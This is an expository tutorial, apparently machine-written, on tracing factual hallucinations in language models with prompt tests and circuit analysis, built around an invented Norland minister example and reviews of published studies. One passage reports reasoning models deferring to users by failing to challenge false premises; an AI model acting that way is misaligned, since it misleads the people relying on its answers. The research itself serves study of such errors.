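# Tracing false facts in language models with prompt tests and circuit analysis

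## What a factual hallucination is and two ways to study one

A large language model is a neural network that continues text by predicting the next word. It is trained on a very large body of writing, from which it learns many facts that it can state when asked. A factual hallucination is a fluent statement by a model that is false about the world and that nothing in the prompt (the text the user supplies) supports. Researchers study these errors in two main ways. They change the prompt and observe how the answer changes, or they trace the computation inside the network that produces the answer.

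Given the prompt "In Norland, Anna Keller served as", a model answers "prime minister", but Keller was finance minister. The prime minister was Tomas Berg, and Keller never stood in for Berg. Norland, Keller, Berg and all the numbers attached to them are invented.

Many researchers use the word "hallucination" more broadly than this. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) separates factuality hallucinations, which conflict with world knowledge, from faithfulness hallucinations, which conflict with the instructions or text the model was given. A summary that misreports its article is a faithfulness error, and it has to be investigated differently because the right answer was in the prompt.

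Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, argue that an answer such as "I'm not sure, but maybe prime minister" is not a hallucination, because it includes a warning to the reader. They audited 91 papers with "hallucination" in the title and found that only 35% defined it as a confident or plausible error, although 23 of the 24 first authors they surveyed thought the field should distinguish hallucination from uncertainty. Their distinction seems the right one to follow, because a hedged answer does not state that Keller was prime minister.

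### Errors that look similar

Some wrong answers were correct when the model's training data ended. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) describes a model whose training data ends in September 2023. Asked in late 2024 about the latest Summer Olympics, it names Tokyo instead of Paris. The paper does not count this as a hallucination, because the answer agrees with the training data, and it also excludes any other statement that some part of the training data supports. It is fair to judge a model against the world as it stood when its data ended, so the definition used here also excludes the Olympics answer. But the definition includes falsehoods that a model repeats from a bad website, because they still mislead the reader and few outside investigators can search the training data to learn whether the website was in it.

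Shared names cause a different problem. If Norland had two politicians called Anna Keller, and one of them did lead the government, the prompt would be ambiguous. *When Names Cross Scripts* (2026), a benchmark on historical figures of the Mongol world, includes seven items in which two people's names are identical after normalisation. Every generative model failed all seven when given only the names, and no rule that uses only names could have done better. The question is at fault because it doesn't distinguish the two people. If the prompt does identify the person and the model answers with someone better known, the error is a factual hallucination. In *Distributional Semantics Tracing* (2025), for example, a prompt about Elon Ganor drew the answer Elon Musk.

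In other cases the user supplies the falsehood. "Why did Prime Minister Anna Keller resign?" contains a false premise, and a model that answers without correcting it has accepted that premise. Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi (2026), in *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions*, built queries from about 13,000 claims, with five levels of presupposition ranging from a neutral question to a demand for an article with citations. Reasoning models current in late 2025 failed to challenge 26–42% of the false claims overall, and 37–70% at the strongest level. The errors grew with the user's insistence, which suggests that deference to the user contributes to them, although the Keller prompt contains no such pressure.

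Finally, a model may give a false answer because it never learned the right one, or it may give a false answer even though it learned the right one. Kim and colleagues distinguish these two kinds of factual hallucination by rewording the question without adding hints. They call the error a semantic illusion if any rewording produces the right answer, and a confabulation if none does and the model never expresses doubt. About ten rewordings give fairly stable labels. Trying more can change a label from confabulation to semantic illusion but never the reverse, so the number of confabulations is only an upper limit on the number of facts the model cannot retrieve.

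One correct answer is weak evidence, though. In their data, one model answered the typical semantic illusion correctly on 17% of rewordings and another on 13%, and a model guessing at cabinet posts would sometimes get "finance minister" right by chance. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, use stricter criteria. They say a model *encodes* a fact if, in most of its gradable attempts, it can either complete the original Wikipedia passage, cut off just before the answer, or answer a question placed in that passage. They say it *knows* the fact only if it usually answers each of four questions correctly, two in each direction ("what did X do?" and "who did it?"). On 2,150 facts, GPT-5 and Gemini-3-Pro encoded 95–98% but could not recall 26–34% without reasoning first. Those facts come from an encyclopedia, so the results may not hold for a minor minister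 in a small country.

Some evidence from inside models suggests that the distinction is real. In *HACK*, Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) sorted the errors of three mid-sized models by whether the model had shown that it knew the answer. They then tried steering, which means adding a direction to the model's internal activity while it runs. Steering cut the errors the models made despite knowing the answer by as much as 22%, and the others by less than 8%. The Keller error could be of either kind, because the model would output "prime minister" in both cases.

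### Hard cases about offices

Now suppose that Berg fell ill and Keller ran the government for three weeks as acting prime minister. The official list of prime ministers omits Keller, but newspapers at the time called Keller prime minister. Is the model's answer false?

In *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025) offer a procedure that settles such cases, or at least shows why they can't be settled. The investigator first specifies a reference world, which is the record used to check claims, and a conflict policy, which determines which record to follow when two conflict. The investigator then labels each claim in the output true, false or unknown, and the output contains a hallucination if at least one claim is false. "Keller served as prime minister" is false if the reference is the official list and the rule is that acting holders do not count, but true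 if the reference is a record of who exercised the powers of the office. If the investigator has set no rule, the claim is unknown and the case should stay out of the test set.

The same care disposes of other awkward cases:

- Keller might have been finance minister first and prime minister later. The answer is then true, yet a test with one expected answer would mark it wrong. (Simhi and colleagues count every departure from a dataset's listed answer as a hallucination, which is practical at scale but would misfile this one.) A year in the prompt removes the ambiguity.
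- Titles do not translate cleanly. A chancellor leads the government in Germany, and in Britain the Chancellor of the Exchequer runs the finances.
- The model might continue "prime minister Tomas Berg's finance minister", which is true and opens with the same two words as the error. The thing to judge is the whole claim.

### Three things "source" can mean

The source of an error can mean the cue in the prompt, the computation inside the model that turned the cue into the answer, or the pattern in the training data that taught the model to compute this way. For example, the cue might be the words "served as" after a country's name, which lead the model to answer "prime minister" whoever the person is. The training pattern might be many sentences in which a country, a name and "served as" come before "prime minister". In *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and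 Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025) point out that separate research communities formed around input features, model components and training data, although all of them rely on similar techniques, such as changing something and measuring the effect.

All three answers can be right at once, and finding one does not provide the others. *Why and How LLMs Hallucinate* (2025) connects two of them by treating fragments of a prompt as triggers and looking for the same associations in Dolma, an open training corpus. *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth* (2025) tests the role of training data experimentally. It added links between family names and personal attributes to the training data, and the resulting errors were confident, consistent and hard to catch with measures of uncertainty. Because the links were added deliberately, the claim that they caused the errors is fairly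 strong.

Searching an existing corpus gives weaker evidence. *HALoGEN* (2025) examined false answers about where US senators had studied and found that, for the Llama models, the correct fact was often in C4, a public web corpus. But Llama's developers had not disclosed their training data, so C4 is a stand-in for it. Finding a fact in a corpus also does not show how the fact affected the model.

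### From the prompt to the answer

Tracing the computation takes a little knowledge of the transformer, the design behind most current language models. The model first cuts the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each into a vector, a long list of numbers. That vector then passes through a stack of layers. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, describe the process in terms of the residual stream: the running vector at each token position, to which every layer adds its output. Leaving out some rescaling steps, layer $\ell$ does this:

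$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \text{attention}_\ell + \text{MLP}_\ell$$

The attention part has several attention heads, each of which moves information from one token position to another. In the Keller prompt, a head could carry information about Keller forward to the word "as", where the model predicts the next token. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layer, sometimes called a feed-forward network, transforms the vector at each position separately. Researchers have found many factual associations in MLP layers.

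After the last layer, the model compares the vector at the final position with every token in its vocabulary and gives each token a score, called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits $z$ into probabilities, with $p_i = e^{z_i} / \sum_j e^{z_j}$. Both candidate answers in the example end in "minister", so the tokens to compare are "prime" and "finance". The logit difference is the wrong answer's logit minus the right answer's, so it is positive when the wrong answer's logit is higher. If "prime", the wrong answer, gets a logit of 15 and "finance" gets 13, the difference is +2, which makes "prime" about $e^2 \approx 7.4$ times as probable as "finance". A model that always picks its top token would also answer "prime minister" if the difference were only 0.1, so the wording of an answer reveals little about how close the logits were.

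The logit difference is useful because the final vector is a sum of the outputs of the model's components. If the rescaling just before the output is held fixed, the difference splits into one direct contribution per component. A head that adds 1.5 to the logit for "prime" and 0.5 to the logit for "finance" contributes +1. A component that raises all job titles equally contributes nothing, which is appropriate because the question is why "prime" ranked above "finance". The difference doesn't include any other token, so an intervention could reduce it to zero while "foreign" overtakes both. The direct contribution also leaves out any effect a head has by changing the input to later layers.

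Single numbers in these vectors rarely have one clear meaning, so researchers look for features, which are directions or units of activity inside the model that stand for a recognisable concept, such as "holds a finance post". *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a common tool for finding them, the sparse autoencoder, a separate network that rewrites a dense vector as a few active features from a large dictionary. A circuit is the set of components and connections that produce a given behaviour. The components may be heads and MLP layers, or features.

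### What each kind of evidence can show

A prompt test is a controlled change to the prompt to see how the output changes. Suppose an investigator replaces "Anna Keller" with the name of another Norland minister, and the model still answers "prime minister". The investigator has learned that the answer does not depend on which of these two names appears. This finding is reliable but narrow, and it requires no access to the model's internals. Calderon and colleagues graded more than four million responses from 13 models this way, including several closed to outside inspection.

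But at least two explanations fit the result. The model may have retrieved nothing about either minister and fallen back on a common phrase, or it may have retrieved "finance" for Keller but had it outweighed by a stronger push towards "prime". Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, note that two models can behave identically while running radically different computations. They add that behavioural tests can confirm that a model has an ability but cannot verify that it lacks one. Even if the model failed on a hundred rewordings of the prompt, it could still have the fact about Keller.

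Circuit analysis can in principle distinguish the two explanations, because an investigator can check whether a signal for "finance" reaches the final position. The usual tools are activation patching, which copies an internal value from one run of the model into another, and attribution graphs, which map how features influenced one another on a single prompt. Patching intervenes on the model's internal values, so it can show that a component affects the output, whereas a prompt test shows only that some part of the input does.

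Circuit analysis has its own gaps. Barez and colleagues explain that an analysis may find a real causal path but miss others that do the same job, and that most methods explain only the choice of a single token. The model might also use a different circuit when the Keller prompt is reworded, so researchers need to test more prompts to find out. And because a circuit can't show that the answer is false, someone still has to check it against the list of Norland's ministers.

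The word "probing" causes confusion between the two approaches because researchers use it both for questioning a model with varied prompts and for training a classifier on its internal activity. Simhi and colleagues list both under methods "to probe model knowledge", but the two give different evidence. A linear probe, which is a simple classifier, might read "finance minister" from the vector at "Keller" with high accuracy. That would show that the vector contains the information, but not that the model uses it. A prompt test shows what the model does with its input, but doesn't establish what information the model holds.

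## Narrowing the error by changing the prompt

An investigator who has seen the Keller error once should first check that it recurs. Chat services usually draw each token at random according to its probability, so one wrong answer may be an unlucky draw. Even average accuracy over many questions varies a little between runs. In *Understanding Tone-Dependent Inference Cost in Large Language Models* (2026), ChatGPT-4o answered the same 570 very politely worded questions ten times, and its accuracy ranged from 87.7% to 89.8%. Results on a single question can vary far more when the model gives right and wrong answers similar probabilities.

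Suppose the investigator samples the Keller prompt 100 times and gets "prime minister" 77 times and "finance minister" 23 times. If the service samples from the model's unmodified probabilities, the natural logarithm of 77/23, about 1.2, estimates the logit difference. If the service reports log-probabilities, the investigator can subtract one token's from the other's instead of counting samples. This gives the logit difference because the softmax denominator is the same for both tokens and cancels out. With an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, the investigator can read the logits directly from a single run.

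The score can change even when the answer stays the same. If a new prompt lowers it from +6 to +4, "prime" still has about 98% of the combined probability of "prime" and "finance". A drop from +1.2 to −0.8 is the same size but changes the answer. Because the score covers only these two tokens, the investigator should also read some full answers, in case the model starts to write "minister of finance".

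### One change at a time

The next step is to build minimal pairs, which are pairs of prompts that differ in only one respect. The two prompts should have the same number of tokens where possible. Otherwise every word after the edit shifts position, which is a second change and makes activation patching harder. The table lists eight things to change and what each change can rule out.

| Change | Example | What it can rule out |
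|---|---|---|
| Person | Maria Lund, another former finance minister of Norland, replaces Keller | If the score stays the same: a false memory about Keller |
| Office | A former justice minister replaces Keller | If the answer is still "prime minister": a confusion specific to finance ministers |
| Country | "In Europe" replaces "In Norland" | If the score stays the same: the country's name as the trigger |
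| Date | "In Norland in 1998", when Keller was in office | If the error persists: a mix-up with another stage of Keller's career |
| Wording | "Anna Keller's post in the Norland government was" | If the error persists: the phrase "served as" as the trigger |
| Language | The same sentence in German | If the error persists: a habit tied to English phrasing |
| Answer format | A short biography instead of a completed sentence | If the biography names the right office: missing knowledge |
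| Direction | "Norland's finance minister was" | If the model answers "Anna Keller": a missing link between person and office |

A correct answer to the reversed question is good evidence that the model has learned the link, but a wrong answer is only weak evidence that it hasn't. *Why and How LLMs Hallucinate* attributes such failures to models learning associations from earlier words to later ones. A model could therefore have learned to go from "Keller" to "finance" but not from "finance" to "Keller".

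Changing the prompt can also introduce a new cause of error. The question "Was Anna Keller prime minister?" puts the wrong answer in the prompt, and the model may answer yes because of the tendency to defer to users that Sathyanathan and colleagues measured.

*Counterfactual Probing for Hallucination Detection and Mitigation in Large Language Models* (2025) makes similar changes to entities, dates, numbers and logic, but in statements the model has already produced. This can help detect a false statement, but it doesn't identify the part of the prompt that led to it.

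### The country or the person?

Changing the person and the country together, in every combination, gives four prompts. "Finance" is the right answer to all of them, because Keller and Lund both ran Norland's finance ministry. The scores are:

| | "In Norland" | "In Europe" | Effect of the country cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna Keller | +1.2 | −0.8 | 2.0 |
| Maria Lund | +1.1 | −0.9 | 2.0 |

The interaction is the difference between the two effects:

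$$[1.2 - (-0.8)] - [1.1 - (-0.9)] = 2.0 - 2.0 = 0$$

The zero interaction and the small gap between Keller and Lund show that the trigger is the country, not a false memory about Keller. If the model had learned a false statement that Keller led Norland's government, and this affected its output only when the prompt named Norland, Keller's scores could be exactly the same, but Lund's would be about −0.9 in both columns, and the interaction would be 2.0. If the false memory affected the output whatever place the prompt named, Keller would score well above Lund in both columns, but the gap is only 0.1.

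Establishing this required both changes. Keller's two prompts alone would show that the country matters, but not whether it matters for anyone else, and the investigator couldn't tell what triggers the error from just the two Norland prompts.

In the "Europe" column, the score of −0.8 means that "finance" is about 2.2 times as probable as "prime", so the model can produce the right office. The natural explanation is that the model has learned Keller's post, but a stronger association with Norland overrides it, which researchers call overshadowing. Alternatively, the model might answer "finance" for any politician "in Europe", in which case it got Keller and Lund right by luck. The prompt "In Europe, Tomas Berg served as" would help to decide between these explanations. Berg was prime minister, so a model that can tell these people apart should give a positive score.

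### Recall, heuristics and guesswork

Right answers that come from luck or surface cues are a general problem in research on factual recall. In *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?*, Saynova, Hagström and colleagues (2025) developed the PRISM procedure to separate such answers from genuine recall. They applied it to GPT-2 XL and two sizes of Llama 2, using sentence templates for seven relations, such as birthplace, and at least five paraphrases of each.

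PRISM checks three things about a completion. The first is whether it is the right type of answer, such as a place name after "was born in". If it isn't, the model is just continuing text. The second is whether the completion is confident, meaning that it is among the model's top three predictions for at least five paraphrases. A completion that appears for only one paraphrase counts as a guess. The third is whether the completion is based on a surface cue instead of the fact itself.

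Saynova and colleagues made up people to collect answers that rest on cues, which they call heuristics. No model can have memorised where a nonexistent person was born, so a confident answer must come from something else, such as a Swedish-sounding name. For the recall group, they kept only completions that were correct, confident and free of the cues they could detect. They also required the subject's Wikipedia page to have enough views that the model had probably learned the fact. For GPT-2 XL, this left 1,322 prompts about only 191 facts.

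They then re-examined 1,209 correct completions by GPT-2 XL that earlier work had treated as recall. They judged that 510 probably relied on heuristics and that 365 concerned facts too obscure for the model to have memorised.

The groups also look different inside the models. Saynova and colleagues used causal tracing, which corrupts the subject's name and then restores internal values one at a time to see which ones bring the answer back. The middle MLP layers at the last token of the name stood out clearly for recall prompts, but no position stood out for heuristic prompts. When they mixed recall, heuristics and guesswork in equal parts, the recall pattern dominated the average, although two thirds of the prompts did not show it on their own. This is a good reason to sort prompts by behaviour before looking inside the model.

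One weakness is that the recall group contains well-known real subjects while the heuristics group contains people who don't exist, so some of the internal contrast may reflect whether the name appeared in the model's training data. Saynova and colleagues also say that their filters let some cue-driven answers through. All three models are old.

Both of PRISM's main methods apply to the Keller case. The investigator can count how many paraphrases produce "prime minister", and can replace Keller with a name that appears nowhere in the training data. If the model also calls the made-up person prime minister of Norland, the error doesn't require any memory of Keller or Lund.

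### Short answers and long ones

A model may get a fact right in one answer format and wrong in another. Obaid ul Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš (2025), in *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers*, wrote 3,000 questions about 600 Wikipedia articles, half of them widely read and half obscure. They asked 16 models with 1 to 12 billion parameters each question twice, once alone and once in a query with four other questions. Another model graded the answers and agreed with a human grader on 92% of short answers and 95% of long answers.

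Most models answered 30–50% of the questions correctly, and all but the two smallest did better on the short format. Nearly every model got the same grade in both formats on 73–78% of facts, mostly because it was wrong both times. The remaining quarter is useful to an investigator because when a model answers a question correctly alone but incorrectly in the longer query, lack of knowledge is unlikely to explain the error.

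Within the long answers, accuracy fell steadily from 51.3% on the first question to 30.1% on the fifth. Earlier results also predicted later ones. After four right answers in a row, the next was right 57% of the time, against a baseline of 30%. After three wrong answers in a row, the next was right 24% of the time, against a baseline of 45%.

Obaid ul Islam and colleagues describe this as momentum, but streaks would appear even if no answer influenced the next, because models know some topics better than others. The decline with position may also have arisen because the language model that wrote the questions tended to put the easier facts first. Asking the five questions in shuffled order would distinguish the effect of position from that of difficulty.

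They also compared the components behind short and long answers in four small Qwen models by setting each component's output to zero and measuring the effect on the correct token's logit. On a scale where 1 means identical, the two sets of components overlapped by 0.316 on average when both answers were correct and by 0.272 when only one was. A classifier using six such similarity measures distinguished the two cases with about 76% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. The gap in overlap is small, but it suggests that changing the format can change the computation even when the question stays the same.

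### Changes that should not matter

Some changes to a prompt should not affect the answer. They are worth testing because they show how much a model reacts to any change.

In *Prompt PerturbAItions*, Shimgekar, Goyal and colleagues (2026) tested whether rude prompts make models less accurate. They added one word to the end of each of 900 questions from three benchmarks on science, arithmetic and academic subjects. The word was polite ("please"), random ("banana"), or insulting at one of three levels of severity. Seven models then had to answer in a single token.

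The harshest insults lowered accuracy in six of the seven models. GPT-5-nano fell from 64.7% to 62.0%, and Gemma-2-2B fell from 24.4% to 15.6%. The random words lowered accuracy in all seven models, and by more than the harshest insults in six of them, so most of the loss seems to come from an odd word at the end of the question rather than from rudeness. Tone may still contribute something, because Shimgekar and colleagues found that in four models accuracy declined as the insults got worse. When they let the models answer freely, the effects were smaller and mostly not statistically significant.

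The random words served as a control change, which alters the prompt as much as the change of interest but lacks the property under study. In *From Architecture to Output*, Sadi, Tasin and Naeem (2026) ran an experiment in which the control overturned the obvious conclusion. The experiment examined why a model that makes one false claim goes on to make others. A popular explanation is that the model can produce the correct facts, but its earlier false claim leads it to make more. If so, correcting the first error should prevent the later ones.

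They asked three models 200 obscure factual questions and collected 111 answers in which a wrong fact led to further claims. They cut each answer off at the wrong fact, inserted the right one, and had the model continue. The share of answers with a later error fell from 92.5% to 48.1%, which seems to confirm the explanation.

Sadi and colleagues then inserted a different wrong fact instead. On the 97 items where the model continued in both cases, 60.8% of the continuations after the new wrong fact had no errors, compared with 54.6% after the right one. The difference could easily be chance (p = 0.38). When they asked the questions afresh, the models answered only 2 of the 111 correctly, so for nearly all the questions there was no sign that the models knew the right answer and could be prompted to give it.

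The two substitutions may still differ, since with 97 items the right fact could be better by about five percentage points. One of the three models also supplied 72 of the 111 answers, and the results might be different for facts the models did know. But without the second substitution, the 44-point fall would have looked like strong support for an explanation that doesn't fit these cases.

The two-by-two design for Keller needs the same kind of control. The effect of 2.0 is a difference between two cues, so it might arise because "Norland" raises the score or because "Europe", which has no prime minister, lowers it. The investigator can test this by putting an unrelated word in the same place, as in "In summer, Anna Keller served as". If the score again drops to about −0.8, removing "Norland" is enough to cause the drop and "Europe" contributes nothing of its own. Naming another country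 would test whether the effect is specific to Norland.

### Does a changed prompt use the same circuit?

One objection is that the two prompts may set off different computations. If so, the right answer after "In Europe" is weak evidence about what went wrong after "In Norland".

Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) provide good evidence for this worry in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*. They traced a separate circuit for each prompt in a simple task where the model should complete prompts like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave the bottle to" with the recipient's name, "Mary". In GPT-2 Small, the circuits fell into two clusters, depending on whether the recipient's name came first or second. In Pythia-160M, another small model, the circuits clustered by surface wording, such as whether the sentence opened with "While" or "Then".

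An important attention head in GPT-2 Small took part in both clusters but received different signals in each. When the recipient's name came second, the signals marked it as the second item in a pair, a cue that isn't available when the name comes first. In this wording comparison, Franco and colleagues traced only prompts that the models completed correctly, so the same right answer can come from different circuits. They also tested a multilingual model on the task in English, Spanish, French and Portuguese. It reused many components across languages, but the signals between them were often specific to one language.

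This makes rewordings and translations risky as evidence about mechanism. Matched pairs reduce the risk, because "Keller" and "Lund" appear in the same place in the same sentence, but they can't remove it, because even one irrelevant word changes the model's internal activity. When Shimgekar and colleagues added "banana" to a question, a feature for bananas became active. They also report that the features most sensitive to added words gained influence while stable features lost it. But they identified the sensitive features by how much each feature's activity varied, so part of that result follows from the selection.

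The objection applies less to the two-by-two result itself than to inferences from it about how the model computed the answer. The result identifies which part of the prompt changes the score, and this holds whatever circuits are involved.

The investigator can also check whether a trigger works outside the original sentence. *Why and How LLMs Hallucinate* does this automatically. Its method replaces random tokens of the prompt with similar ones to produce 512 variants, then looks for the fragment $s$ that most raises the chance of the false output $o$:

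$$\Psi(o, s) = \log \frac{P(o \text{ appears in the output} \mid s \text{ appears in the input})}{P(o \text{ appears in the output})}$$

The search starts with single tokens, keeps the 20 best candidates and extends them one token at a time. The test places the resulting fragment in new contexts, including strings of random tokens, and counts how often the same false output returns. With fragments half as long as the original prompt, this happened 46.5% of the time for a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. With fragments chosen by the next best method, which uses the model's attention weights, it happened 19.8% of the time. The comparison somewhat favours the search, which optimises for recurrence across contexts, while the older methods only rate the importance of tokens within one prompt. Still, a fragment that triggers the same false output amid random text is unlikely to work only in one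 sentence.

### Chance findings

An investigator who tries enough prompt changes will find one that seems to work. If they test 40 changes that do nothing, using the usual 5% significance threshold, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 87% if the tests are independent.

Research on tone shows how this can happen. In *Mind Your Tone*, Dobariya and Kumar (2025) reported that ChatGPT-4o answered 84.8% of questions correctly when the prompt was very rude and 80.8% when it was very polite. The test had only 50 questions, so the gap amounted to two questions. In a larger follow-up, Dobariya and Kumar (2026) repeated the test and got 82.6% for very rude prompts and 82.2% for very polite ones. They also put 570 other questions to four models in seven tones, ten times each. ChatGPT-4o scored 81.2% with very rude prompts and 81.0% with very polite ones, and only outright threats made it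 significantly less accurate than a neutral tone did.

The direction of the effect varied among the other models. Threats lowered GPT-5-nano's accuracy from 82.4% to 71.2% but raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 89.4% to 90.7%. *Does Tone Change the Answer?* (2025) found significant effects of tone on some tasks for a GPT and a Llama model, and none for Gemini 2.0 Flash. Tone affects some models, but the original finding that rudeness helps has not held across models.

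In the follow-up, Dobariya and Kumar corrected for multiple tests with Holm's method. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05 divided by the number of tests, the next smallest with 0.05 divided by one fewer, and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold. In the free-form answers collected by Shimgekar and colleagues, four of the 35 comparisons between a changed prompt and the original reached the 5% level, and chance alone would produce about two. With Holm's method, only the result for the random words would remain significant, not any result for polite or insulting words.

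A correction helps only if the tests count different prompts rather than repeated runs of the same ones. Dobariya and Kumar based most of their tests on the ten runs, which shows that an effect is stable for those 570 questions but not that it would appear on others. The same problem arises with logits, because running the Keller prompt a hundred times on an open-weight model gives practically the same logits each time. The extra runs add no evidence, but prompts about more people and more countries do.

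The best protection is to test the finding on prompts that played no part in producing it. A paraphrase of the Keller prompt is not new enough, because it concerns the same person and fact. *NeuroActiSep* (2026), which detects hallucinations from activity in a model's MLP layers, avoids this overlap by keeping all cases with the same subject and relation on the same side of the split between training and test data.

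For the Keller error, the investigator might first experiment freely with prompts about 20 finance ministers, then write down a prediction that naming the country raises the score by at least 1, and by about the same amount for a minister as for a made-up person. The investigator would then test this prediction on 30 ministers from other countries, using new sentence templates and counting each minister once.

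## How recall of a fact goes wrong inside the model

The prompt tests show that "Norland" triggers the Keller error, but not how that word leads to "prime". To form a hypothesis about this, an investigator needs to understand how a model recalls a fact correctly.

### The standard account of recall

Most research on factual recall relies on an account with three steps. Suppose that the model completes "In Norland, Anna Keller served as" correctly:

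1. MLP layers in the early and middle part of the model add attributes to the vector at the last token of the name. For Keller these might include "politician", "Norland" and "finance". Researchers call this step enrichment.
2. Attention heads pass the relation, which is the kind of fact the prompt asks for, to the last position. In this prompt "served as" expresses the relation and already stands at the end, so it doesn't have far to travel.
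3. Attention heads in later layers copy the attribute that matches the relation from the name to the last position, where it raises the logit for "finance". This step is extraction.

Enrichment happens at the last token of the name because these models can use only the current and earlier tokens at each position. At "Anna", those tokens don't yet identify which Anna the prompt is about.

In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng and colleagues (2022) introduced the causal tracing that Saynova and colleagues later used, and found that middle MLP layers at the last token of the subject had a large effect on recall. In *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, Geva and colleagues (2023) blocked attention between chosen positions to see when information moved, and described the three steps of recall in roughly their present form. Both groups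 studied GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, which are small and old by current standards, and used facts that fit into one short sentence.

In the Keller prompt the country comes before the name, so "Norland" can affect the answer by two routes. It can change what the model adds to the vector at "Keller", or it can act directly on the last position. Replacing "Norland" with "Europe" affects both routes at once.

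### Where recall can fail

Different failures should produce different patterns in prompt tests.

| Failure | What happens inside | What prompt tests should show |
|---|---|---|
| Missing attribute | Enrichment adds nothing about Keller's post | No wording gives the right answer more often than guessing would |
| Failed extraction | "Finance" is present at the name, but later heads don't select it | Some wordings or answer formats give the right answer |
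| Overshadowing | A more common association with part of the prompt wins | Other finance ministers get the same wrong answer, and removing the shared cue weakens it |
| Wrong period | The model retrieves a fact that was true in another year | The wrong answer fits another year, and naming the year changes it |
| Context against memory | A statement or description in the prompt pulls against what the model has learned | Adding or removing that text changes the answer |

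The rows overlap. Overshadowing is often a failed extraction too, but calling it overshadowing also implies that a particular competing association caused the failure. An answer from the wrong period can also be overshadowing, if the training data contained much more text about one office-holder than about the next.

### Missing attributes and failed extraction

*Mechanistic Understanding and Mitigation of Language Model Non-Factual Hallucinations* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2024) was the first systematic study of which step in recall fails. The researchers took fill-in-the-blank statements from the ParaRel dataset and kept only relations with a single right answer, which left about 80,000 queries. They tested Llama-2 (the chat version), Pythia and GPT-J on these queries, using versions with 6 to 7 billion parameters.

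They took each model's answer to be its highest-scoring capitalised token, and counted a hallucination if the correct answer didn't begin with that token. They dropped queries with no capitalised token among the model's top 50 tokens. This makes automatic grading easy, but it is looser than the definition used here. If the model's first choice was "a" or "the", it might never have written the answer that was counted as an error.

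Yu and colleagues sorted the errors with the logit lens, which treats a vector from the middle of the model as if it were the final one and computes a score for every token. They applied it to the MLP output at each layer, at the last token of the subject. If the right answer ranked in the top 1% of the vocabulary in at least one layer, they concluded that enrichment had worked and called the error an extraction hallucination. Otherwise they called it an enrichment hallucination.

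| | Llama-2 | Pythia | GPT-J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queries answered correctly | 49.7% | 24.8% | 26.6% |
| Errors due to enrichment | 22.1% | 30.2% | 67.3% |
| Errors due to extraction | 77.9% | 69.8% | 32.7% |

The 1% threshold is generous. For Llama-2 it admits the top 320 tokens at each of 32 layers. If a token's rank were random and independent in each layer, it would pass in at least one layer about 28% of the time. Ranks in neighbouring layers are not independent, so the real chance rate could be quite different, but some errors probably count as extraction failures even though the model never had the fact. A token can also rank highly because it suits any subject of that kind. "Finance" might pass for any politician, so an investigator of the Keller error should check whether "justice" and "defence" pass too.

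The figures for GPT-J are also hard to interpret. Yu and colleagues suggest that it knows less about the world than the newer models, but its accuracy was slightly higher than Pythia's, though on fewer queries. Another possible explanation is that the logit lens works less well on GPT-J's early layers. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that the method is approximate and least reliable in early layers, where they look for enrichment.

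Their causal experiment is better evidence for the split because it doesn't depend on the logit lens alone. Using the logit difference as their measure, they added random noise to the vectors for the subject's name and kept the noise samples that shifted the model towards the right answer. They then exchanged internal values between the noisy and original runs, one component at a time, to see which had the most effect. The largest effects came from lower MLP layers at the subject for enrichment errors, and from attention in the upper layers at the last position for extraction errors.

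The extraction result is more convincing than the enrichment result. Noise left the wrong answer ahead in 86% of samples for enrichment errors, compared with 45% for extraction errors. If the model doesn't know a fact, noise that favours the right answer probably does so by luck, so tracing that run is little help in understanding how recall should have worked.

The same percentages are one of three outward signs that Yu and colleagues propose for telling the two kinds of error apart. Extraction errors are fragile, perhaps because the right attribute is already present and a small push is enough to select it. The second sign is how strongly the model associates the subject with each answer, measured from the similarity of their input vectors:

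| Average over the three models | Enrichment errors | Extraction errors |
|---|---|---|
| Association with the right answer | 0.47 | 1.17 |
| Association with the wrong answer | 0.81 | 1.69 |
| Noise samples that leave the wrong answer ahead | 86% | 45% |
| Uncertainty (entropy of the next token) | 4.54 | 4.76 |

In both groups, the subject is more strongly associated with the wrong answer than with the correct one. In extraction errors, the subject is also fairly strongly associated with the correct answer, which is consistent with the two answers competing.

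The third sign, the model's uncertainty, is not a reliable way to decide between the two explanations. According to the paper's text, models are less certain when they make enrichment errors, but its figures show higher entropy, meaning less certainty, for extraction errors. The gap is also small.

Changing one word of the Keller prompt reverses the answer, so the error looks more like a failed extraction than a missing attribute. But adding random noise to a name's vector is a different kind of change from replacing the country in a prompt, and Yu and colleagues used paraphrases only to evaluate a fine-tuning method for repairing errors, not to sort them.

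### When a more common association wins

Calling an error an extraction failure leaves open why the model gave the wrong attribute. One explanation is overshadowing: the same background often appeared with one answer in training, and the model gives that answer even when the correct answer for a less common subject is different.

Huang, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Pierce the Mists, Greet the Sky*, studied how this develops during training, using a framework they call PhantomCircuit. They trained models of four sizes, from 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, on statements made of random tokens. Each statement had four background tokens, one name token and one answer token. The statements were grouped by background. In each group, 5, 25 or 100 names shared one answer, and a single name had a different answer. In terms of the example, a group might contain 25 prime ministers of Norland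 and one finance minister.

They measured overshadowing as a ratio:

$$RO = \frac{p(\text{common answer} \mid \text{rare name})}{p(\text{common answer} \mid \text{common name})}$$

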